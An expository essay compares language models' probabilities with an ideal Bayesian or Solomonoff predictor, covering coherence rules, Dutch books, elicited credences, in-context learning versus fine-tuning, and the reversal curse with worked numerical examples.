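# Inconsistent probabilities in language models compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor

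## What would a perfect Bayesian predictor of text have to satisfy?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it returns a probability for every word that might come next, and a chatbot writes its answers by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. Probability theory requires a model's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they often aren't. For example, a model that gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance should give a dry day a 30% chance, and two clues to a question should lead to the same answer in either order, unless the order is itself a clue.

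A Bayesian predictor is a natural standard for measuring inconsistency in a language model's probabilities. This idealized forecaster keeps many hypotheses about where the data come from, weights each one by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted the data so far, and averages their predictions. The most ambitious version, Solomonoff induction, includes every computable process among its hypotheses. Nobody can run it, and philosophers doubt how much it can tell us about actual models. But the rules useful for testing language models also hold for much simpler Bayesian predictors.

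### One token at a time

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive language model assigns a probability to each next token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, by the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Suppose the text is "the cat sat", with one token per word. A model assigns P(the) = 1/16 for the first token, then P(cat | the) = 1/32 and P(sat | the cat) = 1/8, where the vertical bar means "given". The probability of the text is the product of these, 1/16 × 1/32 × 1/8 = 1/4096.

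Developers train such a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower its log loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and the three words have losses of 4, 5 and 3 bits. Their total, 12 bits, is also minus the logarithm of 1/4096, the probability of the three words together. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) derives the same equality for sequences of any length. Training a model to predict each next token therefore amounts to training it to give whole documents a higher probability.

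### Averaging over hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor computes the probability of a text x as a mixture. Each hypothesis h has a weight w(h), its prior probability, and gives the text a probability of its own:

P(x) = Σ w(h) P(x | h), summing over all hypotheses h

Suppose a diary has one word per day, "rain" or "sun". Under one hypothesis, the writer lives in a wet town, where each day is rainy with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Under the other, the town is dry and the probability is 0.2. If the predictor gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, its probability of rain on the first day is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

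The diary opens with "rain". The predictor updates each weight by multiplying it by the probability of rain under that hypothesis, which gives 0.4 for the wet town and 0.1 for the dry one. It then divides both by their sum to get new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of rain on the second day is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A perfect Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses even when one is clearly ahead. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) gives an example where the leading hypothesis has weight 0.95 and assigns a certain token zero probability, while the other has weight 0.05 and assigns that token a probability of 0.8. The mixture assigns it 0.04. A predictor that had dropped the second hypothesis would assign it zero, and its log loss would be infinite if the token appeared.

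On any text x, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most −log₂ w(h) bits. This is because P(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(h)P(x | h), so P(x) is at least w(h)P(x | h). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the bound. In the diary example the bound is 1 bit, whichever town is the real one and however long the diary runs. Sterkenburg stresses that the bound holds on every sequence, including ones that none of the hypotheses would have produced.

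Language models are trained to minimize log loss, which links them to Bayesian prediction. When each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from a pool, a predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of the Bayesian mixture over the pool by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of difference that is zero only when they agree. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains this standard result. Minimizing log loss therefore produces the mixture, even though no one specifies the hypotheses explicitly. According to *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the match holds at every position and after every prefix.

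These conditions are hard to meet. Networks reached the optimum in earlier experiments cited by Genewein and colleagues, which used sources simple enough for an exact comparison. But a large commercial model is trained on finite data with imperfect optimization, nobody knows the pool, and users type things unlike anything in training.

### Solomonoff induction

The hypotheses in a mixture limit how well it can predict. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every process that a computer could carry out and giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

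Picture a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it an endless stream of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's probability for a text x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. A particular input of |p| bits comes up with probability 2 to the power −|p|, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summing over the minimal inputs p that make the output begin with x

where "minimal" means that no shorter beginning of the same input would have sufficed. Every extra bit of program halves the weight. A million repetitions of "ab" get a far higher probability than a million random letter pairs, because a short program prints them.

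The guarantee for mixtures also holds for Solomonoff's predictor, with program length in place of the weight. Nathan Young (2026) states in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any other process by less than the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the universal machine imitate that process. If a 10,000-bit program describes the true source of some text, the predictor's total loss over the whole text is less than 10,000 bits above that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities. Over a billion tokens, the difference averages less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token.

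Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits the total error of the predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the bound for binary sequences. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probability of a 1, summed over all time, total at most K × ln(2)/2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the true source. If K is 10,000, the total is below 3,466, so on average fewer than 350,000 predictions in an infinite sequence are off by more than 0.1.

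No computer can calculate M(x). Running all programs in parallel and adding up their contributions as they appear gives ever better lower bounds, but Chedid points out that no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print x. Sterkenburg shows, with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no other computable method does as well as M. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some program forecasts all of it without error, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. Every language model is a computable predictor, so each one has simple sequences of this kind.

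The raw form of M also fails a basic test of consistency, because its predictions for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Some programs print x and then halt or loop without further output. Their weight counts toward M(x) but not toward any continuation of x. If M(x) is 0.10 and the two possible next bits give M(x0) = 0.06 and M(x1) = 0.03, the predictions for the next bit are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describe two ways to interpret the gap, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a flaw in the predictor. The most common repair is Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the predictions to add up to 1, here to 2/3 and 1/3.

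Sterkenburg objects that the weights in Solomonoff induction depend on the choice of universal machine, and that for any computable predictor, some machine makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. If so, the question of whether a language model approximates the ideal has no clear answer until someone defends a choice of machine. This seems right, and it is a good reason to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent instead, since consistency does not depend on the machine or the prior.

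### The rules

A mixture of proper probability distributions is also a proper probability distribution, so its probabilities must follow the rules of probability theory. This property is called coherence. The examples below all come from the diary.

- Normalization: the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, or Σ P(a | x) = 1 over all tokens a. After one rainy day, rain has 0.68 and sun 0.32.
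- Additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). "Rain, sun" and "sun, rain" each have probability 0.16, so exactly one rainy day in the first two has 0.32.
- The product rule: P(A and B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B). Two rainy days have probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, whether one starts from the first day or the second. (In logarithms this equality has a counterpart for program lengths, the symmetry of information.)
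- The law of total probability: if exactly one of A₁, A₂ and so on must happen, P(B) = Σ P(Aᵢ) P(B | Aᵢ). Rain on day two has 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.5. Summing in this way over all the routes to an event is marginalization.
- Bayes' theorem: P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E). After one rainy day the wet town has 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8.
- Order-invariance, for exchangeable data: P(x₁, …, xₙ) is the same for every ordering of the observations. Two rainy days and a sunny one have probability 0.08 in any order.

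Unlike the other five properties, order-invariance doesn't apply to every coherent predictor. It applies only when order makes no difference to probability under the predictor's hypotheses. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" should not have equal probabilities, and a diary from a place with a monsoon would not be exchangeable either. The property is useful because of a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. If an infinite series of observations is exchangeable, its distribution must be a mixture of hypotheses under each of which the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. The earlier diary example has this form. Anyone who treats the order as irrelevant must therefore average over such hypotheses and satisfy the martingale property, which requires the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one.

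### Sure losses

The classic argument that probabilities should add up to 1 is about betting. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The forecaster should then accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells the forecaster both tickets, the forecaster pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, for a certain loss of 10 cents.

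| Tomorrow | Cost of both tickets | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| No rain | 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together guarantee the bettor a loss. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them.

The general result, de Finetti's coherence theorem, originates in *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937). *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), states that a finite set of probabilities escapes every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over all the relevant possibilities agrees with it. Any violation of the rules of probability therefore allows a sure loss, and only a violation does, at least when the number of bets is finite. Andrews also measures how bad a violation is by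 the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake. With 50-cent stakes on each side of the example above, that profit is 0.05.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects decades of philosophers' objections to the argument: a forecaster can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and would be sure to gain if the bookmaker took the wrong side by mistake. These objections mostly don't matter for a language model that never bets, since the bets serve only to expose a conflict among its probabilities. A more serious objection is that a common version of the axioms gives every logical truth probability 1, but no procedure can decide in general which sentences are logical truths. Someone who gives a difficult theorem a probability of 0.5 may be reasonable but is still incoherent. No actual computer can achieve full coherence, just as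 none can compute Solomonoff's M.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherence requires probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not to be accurate. A forecaster in the Sahara who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent, and no bookmaker can build a Dutch book from those two numbers. A forecaster who gives 2% and 99% is far more useful, even though those probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 101%.

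Calibration and accuracy describe how well probabilities match actual outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. A forecaster can be calibrated without skill by giving the average local frequency of rain as the forecast every day. Log loss measures accuracy, which also depends on how well the forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

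*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that a self-consistent predictor can still be very inaccurate. Its example is a rule that predicts a coin of unknown bias by using the fraction of heads so far as the probability of heads. The rule's forecast converges to the true bias and is self-consistent in the sense that, under the rule's own probabilities, the expected next forecast equals the current one. But after three heads in three tosses, the rule gives tails a probability of zero. Any coin that can land both ways has some chance of landing heads three times and then tails, so the rule's expected log loss is infinite. A Bayesian rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts gives tails a probability of 1/8 at the same point, so its log loss is 3 bits if the next toss is tails.

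A coherence test can therefore show that a model falls short of the ideal predictor, but not that it matches it. Andrews makes the same point about the underlying beliefs, which can be coherent and still terrible. The great practical advantage of these tests is that nobody has to know the right answer, so a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions about next year's events and find contradictions in its answers today.

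### One stream of evidence, two ways of learning

Solomonoff's predictor has no training phase. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that to compare it with a neural network one might hand it the entire training corpus as the opening of its sequence. The user's prompt is then simply more of the same sequence, and the prediction is

P(answer | corpus, prompt) = P(corpus, prompt, answer) / P(corpus, prompt)

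A fact in the corpus and a fact in the prompt are both evidence, and the same rule of conditional probability handles them.

Young later criticized this approach because joining documents together puts them in some order, which an ideal predictor will treat as data. If the corpus is alphabetical, the predictor will assign a higher probability to a next document that continues the alphabet. Young instead places a prior over universal machines and updates it on the documents as a collection. The update multiplies each machine's weight by the probabilities that machine gave to the individual documents, so their order does not affect the result. The prompt and its continuation then form one more document. Young proves that these predictors form the same class as Solomonoff's. The two versions treat the evidence differently, but in both, the training data and the prompt update the weights on a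 single set of hypotheses.

A language model learns in two ways. During training, an optimization procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each batch of text. When someone uses the model, the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to the prompt only through its internal activations, which is called in-context learning. The design doesn't guarantee that both kinds of learning would change the model's predictions in the same way given the same text.

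*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's answers differed depending on whether it received facts in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. The researchers made up facts using nonsense words and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One set had 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Before the model was given these statements, it did no better than chance on questions such as how troff relate to yomp. It did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning, and much better with the statements in the prompt. On a larger set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of categories, the prompt again worked better overall, but it had almost no advantage for categories about which the articles gave only one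 fact.

One remedy is to have a model read the training facts in its prompt and write down rephrasings and consequences, which are then added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. The additions would not help a perfect Bayesian predictor, because the original facts already imply them and they contain no new evidence. The experiment shows that the same sentences can support different conclusions depending on whether they appear in a model's prompt or its training data, though a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on an older model may be a poor stand-in for full training.

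Training a model on a text and putting the text in its prompt also have different side effects. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) measured how much each of 1,320 short texts with outlandish content raised the probability of its keyword in other contexts. When models learned the texts through training, the increase was related to how probable the keyword had been beforehand. This relation was much weaker when the same texts were in the prompt.

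*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both kinds of learning by the number of bits they save on later questions. The expected saving is the information that the memory holds about the question, plus a correction to the model's prior over outputs, minus a decoding loss. The decoding loss is the amount by which the model's prediction falls short of the best one its memory would allow. An ideal predictor has zero decoding loss for both kinds of learning, but a model that has stored two premises and misses their conclusion has a positive one.

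A test of coherence therefore has to specify whether the evidence is in the prompt or in the training data. Shuffling the examples in a prompt tests in-context learning, while shuffling the training documents tests the optimization procedure, and a model can pass either test and fail the other.

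## In what sense can a language model's probabilities be inconsistent?

An autoregressive language model with a fixed tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is designed to define a single probability distribution over token sequences, so its probabilities for those sequences cannot break the rules of probability. Yet researchers keep finding contradictions in what language models predict. They use "inconsistent" in several senses, and a model could be inconsistent in some of them even if it predicted text perfectly.

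### Why the rules hold automatically

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so normalization holds after every possible opening. The chain rule then takes care of the rest. Adding up the probabilities of every three-token opening that begins with x₁, x₂ gives

Σ P(x₁, x₂, a) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) × Σ P(a | x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁), summing over all tokens a

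because the last sum is 1. An opening therefore always has the same probability as all its continuations together. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) uses this as a definition: the probability of an opening is the total probability of the complete strings that begin with it.

The distribution even contains coherent answers to questions that nobody puts to the model, such as which word is missing from "the … sat". Suppose that only "cat" and "dog" fit. After "the", the model gives each of them 1/32, and it gives "sat" 1/8 after "the cat" and 1/16 after "the dog". By Bayes' theorem,

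P(cat | the … sat) = (1/32 × 1/8) / (1/32 × 1/8 + 1/32 × 1/16) = 2/3

A language model's probabilities for all finite texts can add up to less than 1, with the rest going to texts that never end. Models stop writing when they produce a special end-of-text token, and some badly designed models might never produce it. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two letters. At each step until it writes its first b, the model stops with probability 0.1, writes an a with probability 0.7 and writes a b with probability 0.2. After a b, it writes b forever. Finite texts have a total probability of 1/3, and endless texts have the other 2/3. Unlike in Solomonoff's M, the predictions at each step still add up to 1. The paper also proves that the problem never arises for transformers, the type of neural network behind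 nearly all current language models.

### Two routes to the same text

Probabilities can contradict each other when there are two ways to compute the probability of the same text. A researcher can split the text into tokens in two different ways, or compare a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. Each calculation may be coherent by itself, but a perfect Bayesian predictor would get the same probability from both.

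The comparison is fair only if both methods calculate the probability of the same event. In the example above, the model's distribution gives "cat" a probability of 2/3. If someone instead types an instruction to fill in the missing word, the model might answer "cat" with probability 0.95. These numbers don't conflict, because the instruction is a different text and people respond to it differently.

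Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, find this mistake in several published tests. In one example, a text predictor given the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" about as often as writers do. But if the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the right answer is always "are", as long as it is the most common continuation. An earlier study treated the difference between the two probabilities as a failure of the model. Wagner and Abend make the same criticism of a test by Wagner and colleagues, which used instructions to fill in missing words in place of one of the routes.

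### Coherent but strange

A model can also be coherent over every text and still make predictions that no reasonable Bayesian mixture would. In the rain diary, the mixture of a wet and a dry town gives any order of two rainy days and a sunny one a probability of 0.08. A model could agree with the mixture for the first two days, but then give rain a probability of 0.7 after "rain, sun" and 0.3 after "sun, rain". Its probability for "rain, sun, rain" would be 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.112, and for "sun, rain, rain" it would be 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.048. These are different texts, so their probabilities can differ without allowing a bookmaker to build a Dutch book. But no mixture of towns where each day's weather is independent of the others could produce them.

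The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not raise the probability of "B is A", can be a failure of this sort. Because the two sentences are different strings, the axioms of probability alone don't connect them, but hypotheses about the world do.

Calling such a model inconsistent requires specifying which hypotheses are reasonable, because every distribution over text is a Bayesian mixture if the distribution itself is the only hypothesis, with a weight of 1. The strange diary model would forecast well in a place where wet and dry days tend to alternate. The strength of a test of this kind therefore depends on how well its assumptions about the data are justified, for instance the assumption that order carries no information.

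Training on new text also leaves the model coherent, even if its new distribution isn't the old one conditioned on that text.

### Conflicting claims about the world

Many reported contradictions are between the probabilities a model gives to claims, rather than to texts. A researcher asks the model how likely a claim is and records the number it writes, or asks whether the claim is true and records the probability it gives to an answer such as "yes". These elicited probabilities should satisfy identities such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, departs from such identities in ways that resemble human errors.

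In the model's distribution over text, however, "How likely is A?" and "How likely is not A?" are two separate prompts, and the probabilities of the possible replies to each add up to 1. The replies conflict only if someone reads them as the beliefs of a single forecaster. A good predictor of text has to be able to continue the writings of both optimists and pessimists, whose probabilities need not agree. Andrews therefore recommends assigning the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role.

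### Human errors in a perfect predictor

Suppose a survey asks half its participants how likely the river is to flood next spring, and all of them write "10%". It asks the other half how likely it is that heavy snow will melt quickly and the river will flood, and all of them write "20%". The answers conflict because the river floods in every case the longer question describes. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more likely than a claim it contains.

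A perfect predictor of the completed forms repeats both numbers:

P("10%" | flood question) = 1

P("20%" | snow-and-flood question) = 1

This is consistent with the rules of probability over strings, because one probability is conditioned on the form containing the flood question and the other on it containing the longer question. If the two versions are equally common, the predictor assigns probability 0.5 to a form with the flood question and "10%", 0.5 to a form with the longer question and "20%", and zero to anything else.

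If the predictor's answers were beliefs, a forecaster who held them would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The forecaster should be willing to sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the river floods, and to buy for 20 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the snow melts quickly and the river floods. These two trades cost the forecaster 10 cents at the outset. Whenever the bought ticket pays out, the sold one does too, so the forecaster can't recover the 10 cents.

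Removing the contradiction would make the predictor worse at its task. If it moved half of its probability on the longer question from the answer "20%" to the answer "10%", its log loss would rise by one bit on every such form, and moving all of it would make the loss infinite.

A test of elicited probabilities alone therefore cannot show that a model predicts text badly, because the researcher also has to know what people write. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* made a similar comparison between a large dataset of human decisions and the outputs of models including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The models made people too rational both when predicting their choices and when simulating them, so a perfect predictor of the same people would have looked less rational than these models did.

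### Text, guesses and chances

Wagner and Abend trace much of the confusion to three distributions that researchers tend to equate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers mention heads more often than that, a model that continues stories about the coin should give "heads" a probability above 60%. A model that tries to guess the next toss should answer "heads" every time, because this gives it the most correct guesses. A model asked for the chance of heads should write "60%".

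These differences matter more when many people are wrong. Wagner and Abend cite a survey of American adults in which about 10% said the Earth is flat. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to people's opinions would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, although the scientific evidence does not support a 10% probability. Text would be a skewed record of the world even if writers had no false beliefs. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and earlier research found that language models were biased toward describing bananas as green.

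Wagner and Abend conclude that treating the probability of an answer word as a belief is a category error, and that a model should state its probabilities in its answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but think better training could fix this.

This is a good rule for a system that is supposed to forecast. It doesn't apply to a pure text predictor, for which a stated number is just more text to imitate, as in the river survey. Chatbots fall in between. Their developers first train them to predict text, then train them on examples of helpful answers and reward responses that people prefer. When a chatbot offers "10%" and "20%" as forecasts about the river, at least one is wrong, whatever the survey participants wrote.

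### Can a next-word predictor be rational?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should expect coherent beliefs from such systems at all. Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that predicting the next word is incompatible with ideal rationality. His argument has three premises:

- An ideally rational model's probabilities for answers depend on the meaning of the question. "Yes" to "Is A true?" must be as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence, and counts the reversal curse as a violation.
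- The model writes either its most probable answer or one that it samples from its distribution.
- The model is uncertain about likelihoods, so it spreads its probability over several possible answers to a question such as "How likely is A?".

In Goldstein's example, claims A and B cannot both be true. The model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are, and each hypothesis is coherent.

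| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

For A and for B, the hypotheses all give different probabilities, so the model gives the answer from the hypothesis with the most weight. For "A or B", two hypotheses give 30%, and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the remaining 0.4. The model therefore gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", which should be 70%. A bettor who used these probabilities to price $100 tickets would buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and be certain to lose $40. Sampling doesn't help, because it can also produce different answers to the same question.

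A person with the same uncertainty would average over the hypotheses, as a Bayesian predictor does, and answer 21%, 25% and 46%. The first two add up to the third because averaging preserves addition, unlike picking the most probable value.

Goldstein accepts that the argument fails within a single conversation. If the model can see that it has already answered 30% and 40%, it can work out that the next answer should be 70%. The incoherence arises when someone asks each question in a fresh conversation, which is how researchers usually collect forecasts. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might have its own coherent agent, even if the underlying model has no stable beliefs.

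The premise about uncertainty seems the weakest. A model could compute the averages internally and put nearly all its probability on "21%", "25%" and "46%". Goldstein argues that training works against this. Human statements about likelihood vary as much as statements about anything else, so a model that predicts them well must spread its probability, and developers often add a penalty for extreme predictions.

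This reply is plausible for a model trained only on human text, but such a model can also be expected to violate semantic coherence wherever people do. Goldstein expects these violations to be limited, because people mostly reason consistently. The reply is less convincing for models trained on forecasting itself, where reporting the average earns a better score than reporting the favorite hypothesis. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced contradictions, even though the training did not target them. Goldstein shows how coherent uncertainty can lead to incoherent answers, but the "never" in his title is too strong.

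### Beliefs inside the model

Another way to defend coherent beliefs is to look for them in the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Goldstein discusses a 2024 proposal of this kind by Thomas Hofweber, Peter Hase, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal. They define a credence, or degree of belief, using the model's next-token probabilities after the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

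Assent includes "yes", "sure" and every other way of agreeing, and dissent includes every way of disagreeing. If the model gives 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Credences defined this way can be incoherent, because the credences in p and not-p come from different prompts and may not add up to 1.

Hofweber et al. argue that whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1 depends on what the model is for. If a model has only learned to predict text, it is correct when it matches the text, which is full of contradictions, so coherent probabilities may even be a mistake. Once developers have fine-tuned a model to be truthful, its probabilities should be coherent, because the truth contains no contradictions.

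They support this with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The error of a set of credences is measured by its Brier score, the sum of the credences' squared distances from 1 for true claims and from 0 for false ones. The forecaster who gave rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5 scores 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have less error in both cases, scoring 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has less error whatever happens, so anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

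Goldstein objects that these credences don't function as beliefs, because people combine beliefs with desires to decide which action is best, whereas a model's token probabilities produce its words directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also includes use among its criteria for belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Goldstein admits that a network could develop something like desires internally, but argues that its behavior would still lack the coherence of rational action.

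Newer evidence suggests that models' behavior fits their supposed beliefs fairly well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a hidden degree of belief, inferred from answers to several prompts, could explain models' decisions when screening for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the inferred beliefs were useful for predicting behavior, and the probabilities that models stated were relatively good measures of those beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal activations. These were rarely exactly coherent, but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. This degree of coherence is enough for belief as psychologists attribute it to people, but not for Goldstein's ideal.

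The difference between guesses and chances is a harder problem for the definition of credence. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race. A model that tries to answer as many questions correctly as possible should say "no" when asked whether each horse will win. Its credence in each horse is then zero, although one of them must win. If training instead applied log loss to the actual results, the model would learn to give "yes" a probability of 1/3 for each horse. Two models that know equally much about the race can therefore have coherent or incoherent credences under the same formula, depending on how their training scored the answers.

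Even when the norm of coherence clearly applies, a contradiction is hard to interpret. A chatbot is first trained to imitate text, some of it inconsistent, and then trained to answer truthfully. An inconsistent answer may mean that the later training failed, or that the model is imitating inconsistent text as it first learned to do. Hofweber and his co-authors propose to distinguish these explanations by training models from scratch on artificial text whose consistency they control.

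## Does a model that learns "A is B" also learn "B is A"?

"Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" state the same invented fact. A person who knows who composed a piece can say it in either order, but language models trained on only one of these sentences usually fail to learn the other. This failure, called the reversal curse, doesn't violate the axioms of probability, so to judge it we have to work out what a predictor with reasonable hypotheses would do.

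### What an ideal predictor would do

Suppose a predictor has 1,000 candidates for the composer of a piece D and no reason to favor any of them. After "The composer of D is", each name has a probability of 0.001. The predictor then reads "N is the composer of D" in a source that names the right composer 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 999 names at random. By Bayes' theorem,

P(N composed D | sentence) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1/999) = 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.9

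If the next person to write "The composer of D is" knows the answer, the predictor should now give N a probability of 0.9. Its log loss when N appears then falls from about 10 bits to 0.15 bits. If that person instead makes mistakes as often as the first source, and independently of it, the probability should be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In both cases, the probability of N rises more than 800-fold.

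The calculation assumes that the description fits exactly one person. If N plays in an orchestra of 20 and writers mention all the players equally often, even a fully trusted sentence about N should raise the probability of N after "A player in the orchestra is" to only 1/20. The calculation also assumes that the reversed sentence follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid reversal. "Alice is Bob's mother" implies "Bob is Alice's child", but not "Bob is Alice's mother".

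The calculation also makes two assumptions about how people write. The first is that anyone who begins "The composer of D is" continues with a name, since endings such as "a recluse" take probability away from every candidate. The second is that the choice to begin with the description gives no clue to who the composer is. Relaxing these assumptions changes the exact figure, but the rise is still large in most realistic cases.

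### Thirty invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. They paired names and descriptions generated by GPT-4 at random. In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another set of 30 the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order, which made 900 short documents per set. A third set presented 30 more facts in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed.

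The researchers then asked about the facts in the first two sets, using new wordings. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

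Accuracy can miss partial learning, because a model might raise the right name's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and still never write it. Berglund and colleagues therefore prompted the models with the descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 fine-tuned models they tested, three at each of four sizes.

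In 11 of the 12 models, the correct name had a slightly lower average than the random one. In the other model, its average was higher by 0.28, a factor of about 1.3 if these are natural logarithms. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the ideal predictor gives the correct name a probability of 0.9 and each wrong name 0.0001, so the correct name is 9,000 times as likely as any wrong one. With a sample of 30 facts, a small effect could go undetected, but not one of that size.

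The researchers tried to make the models generalize by varying the learning rate and batch size, testing models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, repeating the experiment with Meta's Llama-1, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents. None of these changes helped, and neither did the third set of facts.

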